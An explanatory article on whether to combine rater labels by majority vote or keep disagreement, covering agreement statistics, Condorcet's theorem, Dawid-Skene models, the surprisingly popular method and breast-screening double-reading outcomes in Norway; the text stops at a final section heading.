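# Majority-vote labels and rater disagreement: when to settle on one answer and when to keep the dissent

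## What rater labels are and the ways of combining them

Machine learning systems that filter comments, read scans or answer questions learn largely from examples that people have labelled. A rater (called an "annotator" in much of the literature) marks a comment as toxic or harmless, outlines a tumour, or picks the better of two chatbot answers. Developers train a model on these labels and then score it against more labels of the same kind, so labelling errors can affect both what the model learns and how it is evaluated. Because any single rater can make mistakes, careful projects collect several judgments of each item. When the raters disagree, someone has to decide whether to store one answer or keep the differing judgments.

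### One sentence, three raters

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked paid online workers which medical relation, if any, a sentence expressed between antibiotics and typhus. The sentence reported that during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The workers disagreed. Suppose three raters get a simpler question, whether the sentence expresses that antibiotics treat typhus. Raters A and B answer no, and rater C answers yes. The procedure for combining their answers determines what goes into the dataset.

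| Procedure | What the dataset holds for this sentence |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | No |
| Adjudication by discussion | No or yes, depending on who persuades whom |
| Adjudication by a senior rater | The senior rater's answer, whatever the count |
| Soft label | 67% no, 33% yes |
| Disaggregated labels | A: no; B: no; C: yes |

A majority vote gives an item the label that most of its raters chose. If two raters say no to a sentence and a third, C, disagrees, the majority label is no. Unless someone also saves the tally, the sentence looks the same as one on which all three raters said no. The raters can instead discuss the sentence, and C may persuade the other two with a good argument or give in simply because they outnumber C. A senior rater can also decide the label regardless of the count. Each method produces a consensus label, which is a single answer that doesn't record the dissent.

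A soft label records the proportion of raters who gave each answer, but not which raters gave it. With three raters it is very coarse, since the share of yes answers can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers in their task stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. Disaggregated labels are the individual ratings, stored by rater. They can be used to compute the majority vote or the soft label later, but they can't be recovered from either.

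### Why a rater ends up in the minority

Nothing so far settles whether C was right. There are at least three quite different stories to tell about that lone yes.

In one, C made a mistake. C is a doctor who knows that antibiotics treat typhus, and ticked yes without checking whether the sentence conveys it. Aroyo and Welty observed that their medical experts marked relations they knew to be true, but that the sentence did not express, far more often than lay workers did.

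In another, C is a correct minority, meaning that the question has a right answer and only the outvoted rater gave it. Suppose the task was to mark whatever a careful reader could infer. A and B skimmed, but C noticed that a shortage of antibiotics would be a reason to target the insects only if antibiotics worked against the disease.

Alternatively, all three raters may have seen the implication but disagreed about whether "express" covers things that a sentence merely implies, which the instructions left open. Both answers would then have a valid reason, and researchers call this kind of disagreement human label variation. On a question such as whether a joke is offensive, raters may disagree because their values differ, not because they read the text differently.

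The tally is two to one in every case, so a project cannot tell from it which case it has. More raters help only a little. Random slips seldom line up, so a split of twenty to ten is unlikely to consist of slips alone, but either the ten or the twenty can share a misreading. This matters because the right response differs in each case. Voting removes the error when the minority is mistaken, discards the right answer when the minority is correct, and picks a side without anyone having argued for it when both answers are defensible. Most of the dispute over voting is about how often each of these happens.

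All of them do happen. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency will be real uncertainty about borderline items, but much of it could be plain error. On complex tasks, however, the survey notes that the true experts may be outnumbered.

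*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes how easily people confuse these cases. If a project treats the average label as the truth, a rater far from the average is "biased" in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced or careless. A member of the community that a comment targets may know more about its context than the other raters do, and the average may reflect those raters' prejudice. The paper cites a 2023 study by Kapania and colleagues, which found that the practitioners it studied could not separate minority opinions from noise.

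### What agreement statistics measure

Projects usually check how often their raters agree before combining the labels. Raw percentages are misleading because raters who guess also agree some of the time. If 95% of the utterances in a set are statements, two raters who label at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement that chance would produce,

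$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give a small example. Two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They both choose "statement" for 20 and both choose "request" for 50, so $P_o$ is 0.70. One rater uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the raters achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

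Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a wide gap more heavily than a narrow one. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Another measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. When raters score a set of essays, the variance of interest is the real difference between the essays, and the total adds the raters' noise and, in some versions, their biases. The correlation falls below 0.5 when the variance from noise and any included biases is greater than the variance from real differences between the essays.

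None of these numbers measures correctness. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers of the same event can share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement by themselves. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the textbook position that a reliable process is necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. Even "necessary" needs care, because when raters split on a question that has one right answer, somebody is wrong, but C may still be right.

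A fairly high overall agreement figure can also hide a part of the data where the raters lack a common standard. Artstein describes four raters who scored the coherence of replies from a question-answering character. Alpha was 0.79 over the whole set but only 0.10 for the character's evasive, off-topic replies, which made up about half the data. The raters could tell the evasions from the straight answers but could not reliably rank one evasion against another.

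### Voting and the objection to it

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more refined method than the simple vote, a model that estimates each rater's error rates along with the true labels. Cheap labour on the web later made voting routine. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?*, collected labels from untrained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. On all five of their language tasks, which included judging emotion and choosing the sense of a word, the workers' labels agreed well with those of experts. After that it was hard to justify paying experts for everything, and hiring several cheap raters and taking a vote became the usual method. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025, still describes the majority vote as standard practice.

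The case against settling on one label usually starts with Aroyo and Welty's 2015 article. It lists seven "myths" of human labelling, beginning with the ideas that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Their evidence came mostly from medical sentences. One sentence reports that patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium agents (used in medical imaging) showed signs of a particular disease. Some raters labelled the disease a side effect of the agents, and others labelled the agents its cause. Either reading looks reasonable, and Aroyo and Welty say that most experts cannot make the distinction from the sentence. Raters were unanimous on a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, so the amount of disagreement helped show which sentences were clear.

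They turned this into a measurement. Each possible answer is a dimension, the raters' choices add up to a vector, and an answer's score is the cosine between its dimension and that vector. For the split above, with two noes and one yes, "no" scores 2/√5, or 0.89, and "yes" scores 0.45. A unanimous answer scores 1. A developer then gives unclear sentences less weight when training or testing a system.

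This argument is persuasive, but Aroyo and Welty go on to conclude that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and is closely related to agreement and consensus. Their examples don't support that conclusion, and neither does the rest of the article. It reports accuracy figures for the crowd (0.81) and the experts (0.79), which require correct answers to measure against, and it explains what the experts got wrong. If truth were a matter of consensus, a minority could never be correct. The medical sentences show only that some items don't determine a single label, and that a vote hides which ones.

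The method also has to remove careless workers. Aroyo and Welty set aside the unclear sentences, then flag any worker who consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker. They report that these measures are more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers. This improves on counting votes item by item, because a worker's pattern over many items provides evidence that no single tally can. However, the method would presumably also flag a lone expert who kept seeing what everybody else missed.

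From 2021, a group around Valerio Basile and Federico Cabitza named the opposition perspectivism and gave it a programme, which is to keep differing judgments as data because several may be legitimate. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two versions. Under weak perspectivism, a project should gather many judgments per item but may then combine them into one label, even by a weighted vote or a meeting. Under strong perspectivism, it should keep all of them through training and testing, for example by training on soft labels. The weak version therefore allows much of what its supporters criticise. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, make a more concrete demand, that nobody should publish a dataset with only the combined labels.

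Cabitza and colleagues mention a radiology study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 images. Agreement was fairly high (alpha 0.76), but no radiologist agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases. In a study of emotion recognition, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. Few raters, then, may agree with the majority label on every item. The radiologists' majority vote may well be more accurate than any one of the 13, but these figures can't show whether it is.

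Cabitza and colleagues give two reasons for keeping dissent: on hard cases the real experts may be a minority, and on ambiguous cases several readings may be valid. Keeping every label works for the ambiguous cases but only partly for the hard ones. When an expert is outvoted, it saves the right label from deletion but doesn't distinguish it from wrong labels and careless slips.

### What the instructions ask for

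Some disagreement comes from the instructions raters are given. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask for each rater's own view, from prescriptive ones, which give all raters a single interpretation to apply. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive instructions, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators don't deliberately choose either approach.

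They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 raters randomly assigned to three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) |
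|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

All groups labeled the same posts, so the difference comes from the instructions. The control group shows that rewording the question was not enough and that the detailed guidelines were needed. The study covers one task with 20 people per group, but the gap is very large. The result also counts against Munir and colleagues' claim that high agreement scores require a project to eliminate divergent raters or labels, because Röttger and colleagues removed nobody.

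Aroyo and Welty argue that ever more precise guidelines make people choose labels they don't believe in, which raises the agreement score without improving the data. That objection seems right for a survey of opinion. It is weaker for a content policy, where the rater's job is to apply the rule whether or not they like it. But if the rule is badly written, raters will confidently agree on bad labels.

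The instructions also change what a dissenting label can mean. Röttger and colleagues describe disagreement under prescriptive instructions as a call to action, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. The outvoted rater may still be the one who read them correctly. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes checking this by having raters record which guideline they applied to each item, which ordinary labelling leaves out. Under descriptive instructions, a dissenting label may be a sincere belief or a mistake, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

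One line of guidance would settle the disagreement over the typhus sentence. If raters are supposed to mark only what a sentence states outright, C is wrong. If they are supposed to mark whatever a reader can infer, A and B are wrong, and so is the majority label.

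## When a majority vote is right: mathematical models and simulations

The usual argument for voting goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is correct regardless of what the group thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem's two assumptions in modern form. The first is that every rater has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above one half. The second is that raters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one rater got an item wrong does not change the probability that another did. If both assumptions hold, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger (odd-numbered) group than in a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

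With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three raters make errors independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time (0.512 for all three being right plus 0.384 for exactly two). With five such raters, the figure is 94.2%. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is less accurate than a single rater, at 35.2%.

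The 89.6% averages over unanimous and split votes. The three raters agree on 52% of the items, and they are right on 98.5% of those. On the other 48% they split two to one, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single rater, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the two majority votes. So even under assumptions that favour voting, the dissenter is right on one split item in five. By the same reasoning, an eleven-to-ten majority is no more reliable than one rater's answer. A project that keeps its vote counts can recheck the split items and leave the unanimous ones alone.

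The theorem also needs a correct answer to exist, so it doesn't apply when raters split because their values differ.

Independence is probably the harder assumption to satisfy. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, which are confusing. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, and within each group of items they err independently. But if rater A gets an item wrong, it is more likely to be a confusing one, so the chance that rater B is wrong too rises from 20% to 40%. The majority vote of three raters is then right 84.8% of the time, which is half the gain over a single rater that voting would give if all errors were independent.

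| Number of raters | Each right 80% of the time on every item | Each right 40% of the time on every item | Mixed items (90% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 85.6% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

On the mix of clear and confusing items, adding raters improves accuracy up to five raters and then reduces it. A very large group gets every clear item right and every confusing item wrong, so it is only as accurate as one rater. A panel of AI judges that all find the same items confusing would have the same limit.

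According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the assumptions that raters are competent and that their errors are independent seldom hold together. Within one narrow kind of item, the errors may well be independent, but on some kinds the raters will be wrong more often than right. Across all items, the raters are usually competent, but their errors correlate. The entry rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better, using a milder assumption about competence. There must be at least as many items on which raters are 60% accurate as items on which they are 40% accurate, and likewise for every other pair of values equally far above and below 50%. The mixed case breaks that rule because it has items at 40% and none at 60%. Whether a real labelling task breaks it has to be checked with data.

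With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without half the votes. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for repeated samples from one language model, in which the vote converges on the most probable answer. With enough samples, a right answer with a 40% chance will beat two wrong ones with 30% each. But if the right answer has a 30% chance and a wrong one 50%, the proof implies that a vote over 200 samples will pick the right answer at most 0.6% of the time.

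### Weighting raters by their accuracy

A simple vote also counts every rater equally. Suppose that C is right 95% of the time and A and B only 70%, that they err independently, and that both answers are equally common. On one item, C says yes and A and B say no. The probability that C is right and A and B are wrong is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855, and the probability that C is wrong and A and B are right is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. Given this split, the probability that C is right is 0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.0245), or 78%. Over all items, the majority vote is right 88.9% of the time, so the project would do better to use C's answers alone, which are right 95% of the time.

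Weighting the votes would do better still, at least with a larger group. Under these assumptions, the best weight for a rater with accuracy $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 2.94 for C and 0.85 for each of the others, so C should outvote three raters of 70% accuracy but not four. If all the raters are equally accurate, the weighted vote is the same as a simple majority vote.

It is hard to tell which raters are accurate when nobody has the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's accuracy from the ratings alone. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the 1979 paper's example, in which anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated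 all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

The model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of every answer for every possible true label. The procedure then alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the matrices:

1. Start with a provisional label for each item, for example the majority vote.
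2. Treat those labels as true. Count how common each label is and how each rater answered on the items that have it. These counts give the confusion matrices.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Go back to step 2, using the new probabilities as fractional counts, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $y$ when the true label is $k$, then

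$$\Pr(z_i = k \mid \text{ratings}) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

where $z_i$ is the true label of item $i$ and $y_{ij}$ is the answer that rater $j$ gave to it.

The evidence about accuracy comes from how often raters agree with one another, as in Aroyo and Welty's check for careless workers. In the example above, C agrees with A 68% of the time and with B equally often, while A and B agree only 58% of the time. If errors are independent, C is probably the most accurate of the three.

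A whole matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose C labels 60 of 100 toxic comments and 5 of 100 harmless comments as toxic. A "toxic" answer from C then favours toxic by 60 to 5, or 12 to 1, while a "harmless" answer favours harmless by only 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1. Because C is cautious about calling comments toxic, the model gives more weight to C's "toxic" answers than to C's "harmless" ones.

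The method depends heavily on raters making their errors independently. If A and B share every misreading, they always agree with each other, and the model fits the data perfectly by treating both as flawless and C as the one who makes mistakes. An expert who is right against a shared error is therefore overruled on that item, and the model also gives less weight to the expert's other answers. The model must also include an assumption that raters are mostly right, because the ratings would fit equally well if everybody were usually wrong and all the true labels were swapped. Pullin and colleagues build this in by starting each rater at roughly 60% accuracy and giving that starting value about as much weight as eight imaginary ratings. This also helps with the original procedure's tendency to estimate some error probabilities at exactly zero, which can let a rater who supposedly never makes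 a certain error overrule everybody else.

The assumption of a single true label matters most for the dispute over voting. Xu and Jurgens point out that models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable raters and do not allow for ambiguous items. A rater with a defensible minority reading of "express" in the typhus example would appear to have a high error rate. Later versions account for the difficulty of each item, and one that they cite, NUTMEG, estimates a separate answer for each demographic group. But the basic model can help only when the minority is correct and has a track record that the other raters' answers confirm.

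### How much voting distorts a ranking

Developers also use human labels to compare AI systems, and wrong labels may do little harm to the comparison if similar errors affect every system. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STABLEVAL* with simulated raters, so they knew the true quality of every response. They compared majority voting with Dawid and Skene's model and with their own method, which uses the same kind of confusion matrices as that model but does not settle on a label. In their method, a response that is 70% likely to be correct earns 0.7 of a point, and a system's score is the average over its responses.

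They then made some of the raters adversarial. As the adversarial share rose from zero to 40%, the mean squared error of the scores from voting rose from 0.00202 to 0.00842, which means the typical error rose from about 0.045 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 40%, Dawid and Skene's model had the smallest mean squared error (0.00347), followed by STABLEVAL (0.00554). Voting still ranked the systems almost correctly. Its ranking accuracy, which appears to be the share of pairs of systems in the correct order, fell only from 99.8% to 98.8%. When the systems were close in quality, its accuracy was 96.9%, but the other two methods reached only 97.6%.

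So voting distorted the scores much more than the ranking. Presumably bad labels lower the scores of good systems and raise those of poor ones, which narrows the gaps without often reversing them. Voting is therefore safer for choosing the best of several clearly different systems than for judging whether a system's failure rate is low enough to release it.

In Bonagiri and colleagues' results, voting had a smaller error than their method, STABLEVAL, when each item had three labels, a common number (0.00478 versus 0.00571). This contradicts their claim that STABLEVAL's error is consistently smaller. Three labels are probably too few to estimate the raters' matrices well.

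They also applied the methods to real ratings. In one dataset, MT-Bench, 65 raters judged six models' answers to chatbot questions. All the raters of a response agreed only 16.6% of the time. STABLEVAL raised one model's score from 0.478 to 0.622 but ranked the models in the same order as majority voting. When the researchers randomly left out some raters, the ranks changed slightly less under STABLEVAL than under majority voting. On 39 medical summaries with two raters, five of six systems changed rank, and STABLEVAL was less stable than majority voting.

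These real datasets have no answer key, so they can show stability but not accuracy. Ranking the systems alphabetically, for example, would be perfectly stable but would not measure their quality. Like Dawid and Skene's model, STABLEVAL assumes that raters err independently given the true quality, and it lists this assumption among its limitations.

### Asking raters what the others will answer

Estimating a rater's accuracy requires their answers to many items. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that can find the correct answer to a single question even when only a minority gives it. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

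Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said "yes" because they knew it as a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answered "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree with them, and people who answered "no" expected to be outnumbered, so the average predicted share of "yes" answers was very high. The actual share was lower, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

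Weighting the votes by confidence would not have worked, because both sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always succeed, even when the voters are ideally rational. They construct one model of the Philadelphia question and another of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The two models have identical votes and confidence levels and differ only in the predictions.

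| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In the Philadelphia model, 95% of people would answer yes if the city were the capital, and 67% answer yes when it isn't. The respondents know both figures but not which situation they are in, so they predict a yes share somewhere between the two. The actual share is 67%, which is therefore below the average prediction. In any model of this kind with two possible answers, the correct answer gets a larger share than people predict on average, because it always gets more votes when it is correct than it would if it were wrong.

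The experiments covered 490 questions. Three groups of students and other university volunteers judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital, and online workers answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. In the studies that recorded confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting.

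Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia, where people mostly predicted a roughly even split, so the method had little information to use. The gains also depend on the choice of questions. Asking about each state's largest city tends to produce the mistake that the method corrects, and the researchers balanced the trivia questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in earlier tests. The results are good evidence that the method can recover a correct minority answer, but a poor guide to how many errors it would remove from an ordinary labelling project.

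In a simulation with randomly generated questions of this kind, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. The surprisingly popular answer was almost always right in large samples. A majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time, but a majority of 55% did little better than chance. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a 55% majority among a thousand people would be almost certainly right. In Prelec's model, however, an answer can be popular whether or not it is true, and adding more people doesn't change that.

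The theorem requires respondents to hold enough evidence together to settle the question, and to have a realistic idea of how others would answer in each case. If they guess that others will split evenly, the method returns the majority answer. With more than two options, several answers can be more popular than predicted. Choosing among them takes a more complicated formula and the further assumption that people who vote for an answer think it more probable than other voters do. Respondents could also cheat by deliberately underpredicting support for the answer they favour, although a scoring rule that rewards honest predictions can discourage this.

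A labelling project also has to ask for the predictions while it collects the labels, because they can't be recovered from a finished dataset. This makes each label slower and more expensive to collect. The extra time and expense are easiest to justify for questions where raters with specialised knowledge are likely to be outnumbered. Prelec told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that, roughly, "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention." A rater who expects to be outvoted and still dissents has at least considered why others would disagree.

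*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to AI with two rules for combining the answers of several language models. One is based on optimal weights and the other on a variant of surprising popularity. Both rules account for differences and correlations between the models, and they consistently outperformed standard methods in the paper's tests.

Voting had a different weakness when professionals priced the artworks. Most pieces sell for less than $30,000, so anyone who doesn't recognise the artist can sensibly guess low. Each professional takes this into account, so the vote counts the same information once per person. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high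 price from 50% to about 25%.

### Faults that most raters miss

The same thing happens when raters look for rare faults, such as a dangerous error in a long AI answer. Suppose that 1% of items are faulty. Each of three independent raters notices a fault 30% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound items. For 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are faulty, the possible rules give these results:

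| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 300 | 990 | 98.3% |
| Majority of three | 216 | about 30 | 99.2% |
| Any single flag | 657 | about 2,940 | 96.7% |

The majority vote catches only 21.6% of the faults, fewer than one rater working alone. Flagging an item whenever at least one rater flags it catches 65.7%, but also wrongly flags 3.0% of the sound items. The majority vote still has the highest overall accuracy, because nearly all the items are sound and it rarely flags a sound one. Marking every item as sound without checking any of them would also be 99% accurate.

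This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem. Each rater is right on 98.3% of all items but on only 30% of the faulty ones, and for those items a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single rater.

Suppose one rater flags an item and the other two do not. If the item is faulty, the probability that a given rater flags it and the other two miss the fault is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. If the item is sound, the probability of the same pattern is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.0098. The pattern is therefore 15 times as likely if the item is faulty. Seeing it raises the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 15:99, and the probability from 1% to about 13%.

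The lone flag is still probably a false alarm, and Dawid and Skene's model would reach the same 13% if it estimated the error rates correctly. Choosing the more likely label would then mark the item as sound and discard the warning. More accurate weights don't solve this, because the right decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

If $q$ is the probability of a fault, acting on a flag is worthwhile when

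$$q \times \text{cost of a miss} > (1-q) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

When one of the three raters flags an item, the probability of a fault is about 13%, and acting is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. When two flag it, the probability is about 86%, and acting is worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than about 6.4 times as bad as a miss. The majority rule is therefore best when neither error is more than about 6.5 times as bad as the other. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the majority rule causes nearly twice as much total harm as acting on any flag. Above about 280 times, every item should be checked again, even if no rater flagged it.

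A flag can send an item to a further check instead of deciding its final label. In this example, that check would cover about 3,600 of the 100,000 items. A false alarm then leads only to an extra check, which may be a minor problem compared with a missed fault. But the check has to be better than another quick look by a similar rater, who would again miss 70% of the faults.

These figures also assume that raters make errors independently. Suppose instead that 30% of the faults are obvious to every rater and the other 70% are invisible to all of them. Each rater still catches 30%, but so do the majority rule and the single-flag rule, and a second or third rater adds only false alarms. Real faults probably lie somewhere between these two extremes, and no calculation can show where. Finding out requires records of cases where the truth was later established, such as those from breast screening,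 where one reader may flag a scan that another has passed.

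## Breast screening: checking lone warnings against later cancers

Breast screening programmes keep records that can show which rater was right. Two radiologists (called readers) examine the same mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and the programme stores both opinions. If they miss a cancer, it usually keeps growing until the woman notices a lump or a later screening detects it. A laboratory then confirms the diagnosis from a tissue sample, independently of the readers' opinions. This evidence is unusually strong compared with what is available for tasks such as labelling toxic comments, where no later event shows which rater was right.

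False alarms are easier to identify from the records than missed cancers. A woman whom the programme calls back has further tests soon afterwards, which quickly reveal a false alarm, but a missed cancer is found only if it causes symptoms or shows up on a later image.

### Double reading in Norway

BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists independently give each breast a score: 1 for normal, 2 for probably benign, 3 for intermediate suspicion, 4 for probably malignant and 5 for high suspicion of cancer. If both give a 1, the result is negative. If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss the images at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the finding. If they can't agree, they consult a third radiologist.

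One reader's suspicion is therefore enough to start a discussion but not to recall anyone. That suspicion can be very mild, since a score of 2 means the reader thinks the finding is probably harmless.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, compared the readers' scores with later diagnoses for 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. Their counts give the following picture, in which a flag is a score of 2 or more:

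| Readers who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalls | Cancers found after recall | Later cancers among women not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 437,096 | 0 | 0 | 2,385 |
| One | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 340 |
| Both | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 54 |

For 697 of the 3,024 cancers found at screening (23.0%), one reader had flagged the images and the other had scored them as normal. But only about 2% of examinations flagged by one reader led to a cancer diagnosis at that screening, compared with 16% of those flagged by both.

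The consensus meetings were fairly good at deciding which women to recall when only one reader had flagged the examination. They recalled a quarter of these women, and 7.9% of those recalled had cancer. Of the 27,008 they dismissed, 1.3% were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round. The meetings also dismissed 3,234 examinations that both readers had flagged.

### Cancers after a dismissed warning

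An interval cancer is one found between two screenings. Of the 911 interval cancers, 117 (12.8%) occurred in women whose examinations the meetings had dismissed, although those women made up only 6.2% of the total. Their rate was 3.9 per 1,000, against 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both readers had passed. After adjusting for age and for whether it was a woman's first screening, Martiniussen and colleagues estimated that the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high in the dismissed group as in women whom both readers had passed (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.9). The odds of a cancer at the next screening were 2.8 times as high (2.5 to 3.2). For an outcome this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a risk ratio.

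The dismissed flags were informative. If the 27,008 women with a dismissed lone flag had developed cancer only as often as women whom both readers passed, they would have had roughly 140 later cancers instead of the 340 observed. This estimate divides the observed numbers by the unadjusted odds ratios for all dismissed women.

Some of the 200 later cancers may be unrelated to what the lone reader flagged and the meeting dismissed. Even women who were recalled, tested and cleared had a high rate of interval cancer, 3.5 per 1,000. Part of the extra risk probably comes from characteristics of the woman rather than from the spot on the image. Dense breast tissue, for example, makes a mammogram harder to read and also raises the risk of cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian review in which only 42.9% of the interval cancers that followed a false alarm came from the finding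 that had prompted the recall. Their own analysis links cancers to women, not to specific findings, so a later cancer may even be in the other breast.

Compared with women whom both readers had passed, the cleared women had 1.7 times the odds of cancer at the next screening, and the dismissed women had 2.8 times the odds. This suggests that further tests would have found some of the cancers among the dismissed women.

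A later cancer may also not have been visible at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no abnormality in 82 cases. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a Norwegian review of 46 interval cancers, radiologists classified 8 as missed and 19 as truly negative, and the other 19 showed only minimal signs. The Norwegian reviewers knew that a cancer had developed, which makes it easier to see something suspicious in an old image.

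Both reviews cover interval cancers in general. Cancers that follow a warning from only one reader should be visible on review more often, because that reader did see something. The closest evidence is a British audit by Williams, Deane and colleagues, in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021* (2021). Their unit had returned 829 women to routine screening after a disagreement, and 13 of them (1.6%) later had cancer on the same side. That rate is close to the Norwegian figure, although British women wait three years between screenings. On review, only one of the 13 had shown even minimal signs at the time. The number of cancers is small and the unit was judging its own decisions, but the result is a reason not to treat all 340 Norwegian cancers as mistakes by the meetings.

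### Ignore lone flags, discuss them or recall everybody?

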